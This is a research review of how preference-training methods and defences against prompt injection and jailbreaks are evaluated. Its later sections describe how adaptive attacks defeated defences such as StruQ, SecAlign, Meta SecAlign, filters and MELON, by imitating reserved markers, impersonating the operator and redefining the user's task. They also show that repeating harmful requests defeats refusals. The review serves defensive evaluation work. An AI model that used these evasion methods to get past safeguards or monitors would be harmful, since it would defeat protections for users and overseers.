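Poor tuning has caused similar trouble in preference training, which developers use to make language models more helpful and less harmful. A language model assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses. They then collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, labeled to show which was preferred (y_w) and which was rejected (y_l).

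In the older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these pairs to train a reward model r. It scores responses so that σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) approximates the probability that people prefer y_w. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then has the language model write responses and adjusts it to maximise

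E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ].

Here π_ref is the reference model, usually the model from before this stage, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023 to avoid the separate reward model. At the best solution of the PPO objective, the reward satisfies

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + C(x),

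where C depends only on the prompt. It cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, so developers can train the language model directly on the pairs with the loss

L_DPO = −E log σ( β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

DPO is simpler to run than PPO, and by 2024 it was behind many of the best results on academic benchmarks. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that poor tuning had held PPO back on programming problems. They trained Code Llama 34B, an open model for writing code, and counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts passed the tests. The model solved 38.6% of introductory problems before preference training, but only 18.0% after a basic version of PPO. They then improved PPO one change at a time. Normalising its estimates of how much better each response was than expected raised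 the score to 38.1%, adding larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and also letting the reference model slowly follow the trained one raised it to 44.4%. A version of DPO that trains on the model's own new responses scored 34.2%, which was better than basic PPO but worse than PPO after only the first change.

Tuning mattered much less for dialogue. On a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, basic PPO already earned an average reward of 0.706 with Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.611 for DPO. The three changes raised PPO's reward only to 0.718. GPT-4 rated the tuned PPO model's answer better in 42% of comparisons and the DPO model's better in 30%, with the rest tied.

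Xu and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason for DPO's weakness. Suppose the reference model gives three possible responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the data show only that the first is better than the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the second response has zero probability. A model can therefore minimize the loss while giving the third response a probability of 0.9, although nobody has judged that response. PPO's penalty rules this out because the reference model never produces the third response.

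This shows that DPO can fail, but how often it does depends partly on the data. On a safety test with Llama 2 7B, DPO at first produced safe answers only 55.4% of the time. Further fine-tuning on safe responses and removing pairs whose responses were both safe or both unsafe raised this to 95.8%, close to PPO's 99.5%, though the PPO model's answers were more helpful. On harder programming problems, DPO lowered a model's score from 15.2% to 0.0%, and the resulting model produced mostly meaningless code. This collapse is evidence that DPO can be fragile, but it is a poor measure of how well DPO performs when training succeeds.

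*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) gave every method the same computing budget and got the opposite order. It tried three values for each of three settings per method, training Gemma models with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). A larger Gemma model judged the answers against those of the model before preference training. DPO won 69% of comparisons on both summaries and dialogue, while PPO won 58% and 59%. With 200 prompts, gaps of 10 or 11 points are about twice their standard error, and the judge was right only about 70% of the time.

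Two further reasons count against treating this as a reversal of Xu and colleagues' result. First, Spangher and colleagues used an online form of DPO, which gathers new preferences during training and so avoids some of the weaknesses of the usual form. Second, they varied PPO's learning rate, the weight of its penalty and the randomness of the model's output, but none of the three changes that had improved PPO's results on programming problems, and an equal tuning budget is of limited help to a method if it goes to settings that matter less.

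### DPO and its successors

DPO itself soon became the baseline that new methods had to beat. A prominent successor is SimPO, from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*. It drops the reference model, divides each response's log-probability by its length, and asks for the preferred response to lead by a margin γ:

L_SimPO = −E log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l | x) − γ ).

The length |y| is counted in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Meng and colleagues measured success mainly on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares its own answers to 805 questions with a model's answers, with a correction for length. SimPO beat DPO in all four main set-ups, by 3.8 to 6.4 points. They had tuned the older methods too, and reported that many other successors to DPO had no advantage over it.

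Their comparison was careful by the standards of the field, but SimPO's lead has not held up well elsewhere. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with seven successors, including SimPO, and tried at least six values of β and four learning rates. It used Llama and Mistral models, the same two training datasets as Meng and colleagues' base-model tests, and AlpacaEval 2 among its measures. After tuning, every successor did about as well as DPO or worse. This is strong evidence against a general advantage for SimPO, because the conditions were so similar to those of the original tests.

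Gorbatovski and colleagues also improved two of the successors, ORPO and ASFT, by separating supervised fine-tuning from preference training and adding a β. The original versions combined the two stages and had no β. The most important difference they found between methods was whether a method compares the two responses in a pair, as DPO and SimPO do, or scores each response separately.

A smaller comparison had a similar result. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares SimPO with DPO on the open model Tülu 3 8B, using four combinations of SimPO's hyperparameters β and γ. SimPO averaged 62.4 over eleven benchmarks, and DPO averaged 63.4.

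Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tested more variants but did not tune them individually. Li trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B with DPO and 19 alternatives, five times each, and tested the models on school mathematics problems. Eleven of the alternatives had higher average scores than DPO, but none was significantly better. The best, ORPO, scored 53.9% against DPO's 49.8%. Because there were so many comparisons, Li required a p-value below 0.0026, and ORPO's was 0.013. The test could miss a gain of four points, so it does not show that the alternatives are no better than DPO.

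SimPO came last in that test, 11.5 points behind DPO, probably because of its settings. Li lists β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, whereas Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5. SimPO's loss sets a target margin of γ/β between the preferred and rejected responses, measured in average log-probability per token. With Li's settings the margin is 5, which makes each token of the preferred response about 150 times more probable on average. With β = 2.0 and the same γ, it is 0.25, or about 1.3 times. Li's result is therefore stronger evidence against this configuration than against SimPO itself.

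In the table below, higher figures are better, and only figures within the same row are comparable. IPO and KTO are two other successors to DPO.

| Comparison | Measure (%) | DPO | IPO | KTO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, Mistral 7B base model | AlpacaEval 2 | 15.1 | 11.8 | 13.1 | 21.5 |
| Meng and colleagues, Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 40.3 | 35.6 | 33.1 | 44.7 |
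| Spangher and colleagues, Gemma 2B | Wins on summaries | 69 | 69 | 57 | – |
| Spangher and colleagues, Gemma 2B | Wins on dialogue | 69 | 51 | 59 | – |
| *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Tülu 3 8B | Average of eleven benchmarks | 63.4 | – | – | 62.4 |
| Li, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | School mathematics | 49.8 | 52.4 | 50.5 | 38.2 |
| Li, Qwen 2.5 7B | School mathematics | 83.9 | 81.4 | 80.2 | 85.8 |

Neither IPO nor KTO has a consistent advantage over DPO. SimPO ranked last at 1.5 billion parameters but first at 7 billion, and Li attributes this partly to SimPO producing answers in the required format. A ranking on small models may therefore not hold for larger ones.

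New papers keep reporting successors that do beat DPO. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) repeats the finding that earlier successors such as CPO and KTO fail to outperform DPO, and reports that its own method beats every baseline by about 6 points on Llama 3 8B. Meng and colleagues had reported the same pattern two years earlier. The new method may be better, but its authors also hoped for that result. Their finding that the earlier successors fail is more convincing, because they had little to gain from it.

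### What counts as equal tuning

Poor settings can easily change a method's score by more than the improvements papers report. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025), which proposes a rival to DPO, includes tests in which DPO's win rate fell from about 44.7% to 11.8% at β = 0.01, while β = 0.05 gave 51.4%. Good settings copied from another paper may not help. Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained models of several sizes on a dense grid of settings and concluded that DPO needs separate tuning for each model, dataset and measure. Mahadik also found that the settings with the lowest loss on held-back data often did not do best on benchmarks.

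Equal treatment is hard to define when methods have different numbers of settings. *SimPER* (2025), which proposes a method with no settings beyond the learning rate and other shared choices, counts one for DPO, two for SimPO and three for KTO. If researchers try the same number of values for every setting, the methods with more settings get many more runs. For each model, *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) searches three values of β for DPO, and three values of β and five of a second setting for its own variant, N-DPO. With three learning rates for both, a full search would take 9 runs per model for DPO and 45 for N-DPO.

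Extra attempts raise the best score even when they bring no real improvement. Suppose every setting of both methods is equally good, and scores differ only by random variation with a standard deviation s. The best of 9 runs averages about 1.5s above the mean, and the best of 45 about 2.2s. In Li's mathematics test, DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points between runs, so a method with 45 runs would appear about 1.6 points better than one with 9. This is only a rough guide because real searches also include bad settings, but 1.6 points is a large share of many reported leads.

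Researchers can instead give each method the same number of runs. A method with more settings then gets a coarser search, and its best combination may fall between the values tried. *Pre-DPO* (2025) describes a compromise. It tries seven values of β for DPO and twelve combinations of β and γ for SimPO, then searches over learning rates for the two best results of each. SimPO still gets more attempts, but the difference is much smaller.

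Even a fair search over a method's own settings can miss a setting from an earlier training stage that matters more. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) reports that lowering the learning rate during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began, considerably improved the results of both DPO and SimPO with the preference training settings unchanged. If two papers start from different fine-tuned models, tuning DPO and SimPO equally will not make their results comparable.

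### When ease of tuning is the improvement

Some researchers object to comparing methods by their best scores after a long search. Most users can make only a few attempts, so a method that works well with ordinary settings may serve them better than one with a slightly higher peak. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, tested this with Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium model on prompts about safety and helpfulness. At their best settings, DPO and SimPO were close, with DPO's answer scoring higher than SimPO's on a separate reward model 47.5% of the time. This fell to 44.3% when they compared the runs at each method's 75th percentile, so DPO lost more than SimPO by moving away from its best settings.

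This is a different improvement claim and needs a different measure, such as the expected best score after n attempts. Suppose method A scores 50 with one in ten of its settings and 30 with the rest, while method B always scores 48. After n random attempts, A's expected best score is 50 − 20 × 0.9ⁿ, which first exceeds B's score at the 22nd attempt. B is the better choice for someone who can make only five attempts, and A is better for someone who can make fifty. A claim that B is easier to tune should therefore state the number of attempts.

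The computing time each attempt takes also matters. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO took about 20% less time to run than a standard version of DPO, because it needs no reference model. The same computing time would therefore allow about a quarter more attempts with SimPO, even if its peak score were no higher.

The evidence that SimPO is easier to tune is mixed. *ξ-DPO* (2026) argues that SimPO's β is hard to choose because it changes both the size of the updates and how much the pairs with the largest differences count. The results of Ahrabian and colleagues also depend on the range of settings they searched. They tried values of β from 0.01 to 0.5 for DPO, a fifty-fold range, but only from 1.0 to 2.5 for SimPO. They say they widened the ranges until results levelled off or became very erratic, which is a reasonable rule. Still, a wider range is likely to include more bad settings,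 and Li's choice of β = 0.1 for SimPO lies well outside the range they tested. To separate ease of tuning from the choice of range, researchers could ask people who have used neither method to pick the settings, and compare the resulting scores.

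## Why did defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection fail in the same way?

Researchers defending language models made much the same mistake as those who had defended image classifiers. They usually tested a new defence against existing attacks, and attacks designed for that defence later succeeded. Three defences against prompt injection, developed by overlapping groups of researchers, show how this happened. The researchers claimed that each defence improved on an earlier technique.

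### StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the user's instruction and any outside data as one piece of text. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) proposed separating the two. Its system marks where the instruction ends and the data begins, and removes any copies of those markers from the data. The model was then trained on ordinary examples mixed with examples whose data contained a second instruction, which the correct answer never followed.

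StruQ's main baseline was BIPIA, a similar training method without the filter. In most of the tests, the attacker tried to make the model print a fixed word during 208 ordinary tasks. Handwritten injections succeeded at most 2% of the time against StruQ, while one of the simplest succeeded 54% of the time against BIPIA. BIPIA also cut its model's win rate on a test of answer quality from 53.9% to 26.0%, whereas StruQ had almost no effect on its model's win rate. The comparison is not exact because the two defences started from different models, but the gaps are large.

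The strongest attack Chen and colleagues tried was greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a white-box method. It adds a string of tokens to the injected text and repeatedly replaces some of them to make the attacker's chosen answer more likely. GCG succeeded 97% of the time against an undefended Llama model, 58% of the time against StruQ and every time against BIPIA. Chen and colleagues therefore called StruQ a first step and said it was not yet fully secure.

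Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, traced the remaining weakness to StruQ's training loss,

L_StruQ = −log π(y_w | x).

Here x is an input that contains an injection, and y_w is the answer to the real instruction. Minimising this loss makes y_w more likely but has little effect on the probability of y_l, the answer to the injected instruction. A model with a vocabulary of V tokens can produce V^L responses of length L, so raising the probability of one barely constrains the rest. SecAlign instead uses the DPO loss from preference training, with y_w as the preferred response and y_l as the rejected one. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, StruQ lowered the average log-probability of y_l to −140, and SecAlign lowered it to −300.

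SecAlign seemed to solve most of the problem. The strongest of three optimised attacks succeeded against StruQ 27% of the time on a Mistral model and 45% of the time on Llama 3 8B, but against SecAlign only 1% and 8% of the time. Chen and colleagues concluded that SecAlign "generalizes well against unknown and yet-to-come attacks", but warned that future attacks might evade it. Even *May I have your Attention?* (2025), a paper about breaking such defences, describes SecAlign as robust to almost all injections generated with GCG.

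In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) then tested the released models with many injected tasks instead of one fixed word. The tasks were language tasks, such as spam detection, and multiple-choice exam questions. They also adapted GCG to the defences by imitating the reserved markers with similar tokens that the filter does not remove. In the table below, an attack score of 1 means the model always carried out the injected task correctly.

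| Measure, Llama 3 8B | Undefended | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, language tasks | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Adapted GCG, language tasks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| GCG, exam questions | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Adapted GCG, exam questions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Ordinary performance, language tasks | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Ordinary performance, exam questions | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

SecAlign still did better than StruQ under every GCG attack in this retest, which supports the claim that it was an improvement. The evidence is strong for the language tasks, with 50 cases, but weak for the exam questions, where a gap of 0.12 or 0.16 is only three or four cases out of 25. The retest contradicts the impression that SecAlign had nearly stopped optimised attacks.

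Both defences also made the model less useful. The original tests missed this partly because they compared answers from the defended and undefended models with those of a much older model. When Jia and colleagues compared the defended models directly with the undefended one, a judge preferred SecAlign's answers 36% of the time and StruQ's 22% of the time. A defence that didn't make the answers worse would score about 50%.

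The loss was far greater for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and file access. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied SecAlign to Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of such tasks. The undefended model completed 59.8% of the tasks and the SecAlign version 6.2%. No injection succeeded against the SecAlign version, but that is easy to achieve when an agent completes so few tasks.

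The model failed because SecAlign's developers had always placed the injected instruction at the end of the data in each training example, which taught it to ignore whichever instruction came last. An agent's last instruction is often the user's request, so the model responded to it with an empty answer. The SecAlign paper had acknowledged that its tests used only one legitimate instruction at a time.

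Meta SecAlign made two changes. It placed about half of the injections at the start of the data, and it trained the model on its own answers instead of an older model's. The model completed 84.5% of AgentDojo tasks, and leaving out either change reduced this to 15.5%. The benchmark's fixed injections succeeded against it 1.9% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the undefended model.

Meta SecAlign is clearly more useful than SecAlign, but the evidence that it is more secure is mixed. On a set of about 9,100 instructions, the success rate of fixed attacks fell from 12.4% to 4.0%. Under GCG, however, injections succeeded 47.1% of the time on the 70B model and 53.8% on SecAlign, a gap of only about 1.4 standard errors with 208 cases. On a web-browsing benchmark, the share of attacks that fully succeeded fell from 2.4% without a defence to 0%, a difference of only two attacks out of 84.

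The three papers reported that strong attacks succeeded 58% of the time against StruQ, 8% against SecAlign and 47% against Meta SecAlign. The papers tested different models, so these figures alone don't show that Meta SecAlign is much worse than SecAlign. When Chen and colleagues later ran SecAlign on a slightly newer Llama model of the same size, attacks succeeded 28.8% of the time.

### The October 2025 retest

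In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, published a retest of twelve defences in four families:

- Prompting defences add text that reminds the model which instructions to follow.
- Training defences, which include StruQ and Meta SecAlign, teach the model to resist example attacks.
- Filters are separate classifiers that inspect what the model reads or writes.
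- Secret-knowledge defences run a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

They left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads untrusted data, because most of their attacks could not succeed against such a design.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker. The first followed gradients, as GCG does. The second was a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write better attacks, using the defended model's responses as feedback. The third was a search method in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising attacks, with up to 800 queries per case. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in a public contest with $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers chose the attackers they thought most likely to work. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because automated judges can be wrong.

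StruQ failed in every case the team tried. The search attack raised the attack success rate against Meta SecAlign on AgentDojo from the reported 2% to 96%. The team is unlikely to have misunderstood StruQ, since one of the team's main contributors, Chawin Sitawarin, had helped develop it.

The table shows results for six defences on AgentDojo, using 80 attack cases. The fixed attack is the benchmark's standard injection. Nasr and colleagues measured all the rates themselves, so they may differ from the original papers' rates, most of which were close to zero.

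| Defence | Family | Model | Fixed attack (%) | Search attack (%) | Ordinary tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 100 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 99 | 75 |
| Protect AI | Filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 | 90 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26 | 94 | 72 |
| PIGuard | Filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 71 | 39 |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 89 | 58 |
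| None | – | Llama 3.3 70B | 35 | 100 | 57 |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 96 | 73 |

Meta SecAlign still offers strong protection against the fixed attack, cutting its success rate from 35% to 5%. Under the search attack, it resisted only three more cases than the undefended model, too few to count as an improvement. These results therefore support the claim that Meta SecAlign is more secure than an undefended model only for attacks that do not adapt. Nasr and colleagues did not test SecAlign, so the results do not settle whether Meta SecAlign is the more secure of the two.

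Nasr and colleagues warn that the figures in the table are "not necessarily comparable across defenses", so PIGuard's lower rate doesn't necessarily make it the best defence. They were testing whether each defence could be broken, and they ran the search only once per case, although its results vary considerably between runs. With GPT-5 Mini as the model, for instance, the search succeeded 75% of the time without a defence and 81% with Protect AI. PIGuard also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks that the agent completed, so its lower rate may partly reflect a tendency to block more of everything, including attacks.

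The choice of model can also make a defence look effective. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a defence tested only on that model and attack would have earned a perfect score even if it did nothing. Against Spotlighting, the fixed attack succeeded 1% of the time with Meta SecAlign as the underlying model, but 28% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Defences against jailbreaks did no better. Circuit Breakers, a training defence that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, failed against every harmful request that Nasr and colleagues tried from HarmBench, a standard collection. RPO, which adds an optimised protective text to the prompt, failed 98% of the time. In both cases the attacker was the language model trained by reinforcement learning, which had a description of each defence's method. Its feedback included how likely the defended model was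 to produce the harmful answer, so these results do not show how well the attacker would do with only the model's text.

Other retests of prompt-injection defences had similar results. Zhan and colleagues tested eight published defences against adaptive attacks earlier in 2025. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports that all eight failed more than half the time. In a 2026 revision of the Meta SecAlign paper, Chen and colleagues accept that their model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks.

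### Training on attacks that do not adapt

The failure of the training defences resembles an earlier lesson from image classifiers. Adversarial training for images attacks the current network afresh at each step. SecAlign replaces this search with a fixed procedure A that inserts an injection into the original input x:

min_θ E[ L(θ, A(x), y) ].

Here L is the DPO loss and y is the pair of responses, y_w and y_l.

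Chen and colleagues explained that GCG was too slow to run during training because it took more than 30 minutes per example. The model therefore learned to resist the kinds of injection that A produces. StruQ and Meta SecAlign also trained on simple injections made in advance. Most of the attacks that the reinforcement-learning attacker found against training defences instead impersonated the system's operator.

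Training on fixed attacks can still protect a model against some attacks that were not in its training. SecAlign resisted GCG better than StruQ did, although neither was trained on GCG. Researchers mistakenly treated success against one unfamiliar attack as evidence about all the others.

### Detectors

Filters must also avoid flagging harmless text. Some developers report only the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector gives a random injected text a higher suspicion score than a random harmless one. A detector with a high AUC can still be useless if the score above which it flags text is set badly. Jia and colleagues found that the 2024 version of PromptGuard had an AUC of 0.92 on language tasks but flagged 89% of the harmless data. Attention Tracker, which looks for signs that a model's attention has moved away from the user's instruction, had an AUC of 1.00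 on exam questions but missed 69% of the injections.

Attention Tracker caught every standard injection on the language tasks, but it missed 66% in an adaptive attack where Jia and colleagues optimised the text that introduced each injection. Every injection it missed in that attack also made the model do what the attacker wanted. When the researchers optimised the injected instruction as well, the detector missed 96%.

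The newer version of PromptGuard that Nasr and colleagues tested had the opposite weakness. It hardly reduced the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed, but it let almost every adaptive attack through. Many successful injections looked like routine office notes, so a filter could not have caught them without also flagging a lot of legitimate text.

MELON is meant to avoid this by checking what the agent does. It runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from an injection in the data. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked. The rate rose to 95% when the attacker had a full description of the method, because the search found injections that took effect only in the first run.

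### Why text is harder to test than images

A measured attack success rate is a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve. The bound tends to be looser for text than for images, partly because text is discrete. An image attack can change every pixel slightly in the direction of the gradient, but a text attack has to replace whole tokens. GCG uses the gradient only to suggest replacements, and then has to test them. A typical run on a 20-token string tests 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, out of the 10¹⁰⁰ strings possible with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

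A failed GCG attack is therefore much weaker evidence that a defence works than a failed PGD attack on an image classifier. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly with text. Their search attack needed no gradients and usually succeeded within about 100 queries.

The attacker's goal is also harder to define. Text has no equivalent of ε, the limit on changes to an image, and success may be a matter of judgement. Data Sentinel, for example, instructs a model to repeat a secret phrase while ignoring the data, and flags the data if the model doesn't repeat the phrase. Nasr and colleagues evaded it by redefining the user's task so that the attacker's task seemed to be part of it. The model then performed the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, and Data Sentinel did not flag the data.

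Researchers often avoid this difficulty by testing one simple goal, such as printing a fixed word, but results for that goal may not apply to others. In Chen and colleagues' tests for the SecAlign paper, GPT-4o mini followed an injected request to print a fixed word only 1% of the time. When Jia and colleagues injected a variety of tasks, a known handwritten attack scored 0.68 on language tasks and 0.75 on exam questions. Part of this gap may come from the set-up, since Chen and colleagues delivered the injections through a tool, and OpenAI had trained the model to give instructions in tool outputs less authority than the user's.

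People were also better than automated search at finding attacks. In 29 cases that both attempted, at least one contestant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the contestants, because hundreds of people competed against a single run of the search. Only three contestants attempted all 29 cases. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Still, a developer who runs only automated attacks will probably miss some that people would find.

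Agents are even harder to test, because they may read many web pages, files and messages during one task. AgentDojo and similar benchmarks involve several rounds of tool use but put an injection in only one round. An attacker who controls several sources could spread an attack across them so that each part looks harmless. Chen and colleagues say they have not tested Meta SecAlign against injections that reinforce one another like this.

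### Are these attackers realistic?

Developers of defences can reply that such attackers are unrealistically strong. Chen and colleagues' SecAlign paper argues that real attackers rarely have white-box access. This is a good reason not to rely on GCG alone, but it does not apply to the search attack that defeated Meta SecAlign. That attack did not use the model's weights, and it needed a median of only 37 queries when it succeeded. Meta has also released the weights, so attackers can practise on their own copy.

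The objection that the attackers received too much feedback is stronger. The search method had access to the agent's response to each attempt and, when the defence was a filter, to the detector's confidence score. Someone who plants an injection on a web page may never find out what happened. Attackers can sometimes make up for this by experimenting on their own account with the same service, but they are unlikely to see a private detector's scores.

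Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. This fairly tests the claim that a defence is secure. A developer could make the weaker claim that a defence forces attackers to use more resources, and some of Nasr and colleagues' results support it. Among successful cases, the median number of queries rose from 14 for undefended Llama 3.3 70B to 37 for Meta SecAlign. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it rose from 13 to 46 for PIGuard but only to 14 for Spotlighting. These medians leave out the cases where the search failed, so they understate the effect of PIGuard.

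The contest gives similar evidence. With one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of submissions that succeeded fell from 11.1% to 0.4% when MELON was added. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose from 28.8% to 43.7% when Spotlighting was added. The increase does not prove that Spotlighting helps attackers, because contestants differed in skill and some made far more attempts than others. But the fall with MELON was large and appeared with five of the six models, so MELON probably did make attacks harder.

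Making attacks take more effort matters most if something stops attackers from trying again. Chen and colleagues suggested in the StruQ paper that services could limit the number of attempts and ban people who keep probing them. Munirathinam built a detector that becomes stricter with a source that has sent several suspicious inputs. In a test, the detector received ten inputs just below the usual threshold and then, as intended, blocked a later one that it would otherwise have allowed. But attackers may be able to avoid this by using several accounts.

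Filters also stop unsophisticated attacks, and Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors are useful for this as long as they are only one part of a defence. For a service whose main problem is casual misuse, a filter may be an improvement even if an expert can get past it.

### Comparisons of many defences

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, studied 19 jailbreak attacks and 15 defences, and found that no defence was best in all respects. They cite two other comparisons that reached the same conclusion, one of 19 attacks and nine defences, and the other of nine attacks and nine defences. The best choice depends on how much a developer values security, useful answers and low use of computing power.

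Their results also show how quickly a fixed set of attacks becomes outdated. Jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character succeeded on 95% to 100% of harmful requests with Vicuna, an older open model, but on none with GPT-4o and at most 1% with Claude Sonnet 4. Asking directly for the harmful content worked slightly more often, on 7% of requests with GPT-4o and 5% with Claude Sonnet 4. Another attack, which disguises the request as a different kind of task, succeeded 98% of the time with GPT-4o and 60% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4. A test that relied on the role-playing attacks would make almost any defence for a newer model look excellent.

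Luo and Han found that well-chosen combinations of defences greatly reduced successful jailbreaks with little loss of usefulness. However, they tested every defence against the same five attacks and designed none for the combinations. Munirathinam's evidence for combining detectors has a similar gap, because the attacker tried to evade only one detector. That detector caught none of the 20 adapted inputs, and the full set of detectors caught all 20.

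Nasr and colleagues attacked some combinations of defences directly, and adding a second defence did not always help. With PIGuard in place, their search succeeded 61% of the time against the Llama model with no other defence and 64% against Meta SecAlign.

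## Can attack success rates from different papers be compared?

Attack success rates from different papers are hard to compare because each team chooses its own requests, number of attempts and judge. Even when one team measures every rate, as Nasr and colleagues did, the rates may not be comparable across defences.

Suppose researchers test an attack on n harmful requests q₁, …, qₙ and allow K attempts at each. Let yᵢₜ be the model's response to attempt t at request i, and let the judge J return 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The attack success rate is then

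ASR(J, K) = (1/n) Σᵢ max_{t ≤ K} J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ).

The attack success rate is the share of requests for which the judge J accepts at least one of K responses, so it depends on J and K as well as on the attack and the model.

### The number of attempts

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that works 1% of the time. The chance that it succeeds at least once is about 60% in 90 attempts and about 98% in 400. If one paper reports a 1% success rate against a new defence after a single attempt, and another reports 60% against an older defence after 90 attempts, the two defences may be equally strong.

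Knowing the number of attempts, K, is not enough to convert a one-attempt success rate into a K-attempt rate, because some requests are harder than others. Suppose half the requests never succeed and the other half succeed 2% of the time. The average rate for one attempt is 1%, but the rate after 90 attempts is 42%, compared with 60% if every request succeeded 1% of the time.

Published comparisons have mixed very different values of K. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, whose attack varies the settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B, against 31% for GCG, but they used the best of 392 responses per request for their own attack and a single response for GCG.

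Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with the randomness set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks on the same requests and model, the best attack reached 88% and most of the others stayed below 60%. Repeating a request therefore appeared to work better than most of the jailbreaks, though the two teams used different judges to decide what counted as a success.

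Some of the 83% may be false successes, since very random output is often incoherent. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered requests to the same model 100 times each, at a common default level of randomness. A simple judge that checks for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%, a stricter one gave 50%, and the researchers' informal reading gave about 42%. Repetition alone can defeat a model's refusals, but the measured success rate depends heavily on the judge.

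Changing the number of attempts allowed can also reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna 7B. DeepInception, which places the request inside a layered story, succeeded on 32% of requests with one response each. A rewriting attack, which ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each, succeeded on 64%. When the researchers allowed DeepInception five responses and cut the rewriting attack to one search of up to five rounds, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. Both gaps are more than three times their standard error, so the choice of requests is unlikely to explain the reversal. But cutting the number of searches reduced both the attempts and the starting points, so their effects cannot be separated. The researchers also did not repeat the experiment to see how much the results vary between runs.

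### What the judge counts as a success

In their main study, Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 requests from the widely used AdvBench collection. They assessed the responses with three judges. The first, keyword matching, counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third is the language model Qwen3 30B, which scores how specific and convincing each response is. The table shows success rates for four of the attacks, averaged over the three models. PAIR and persuasion use a language model to reword the request.

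| Attack | Keyword matching (%) | Trained classifier (%) | Qwen3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| DeepInception | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Persuasion | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |

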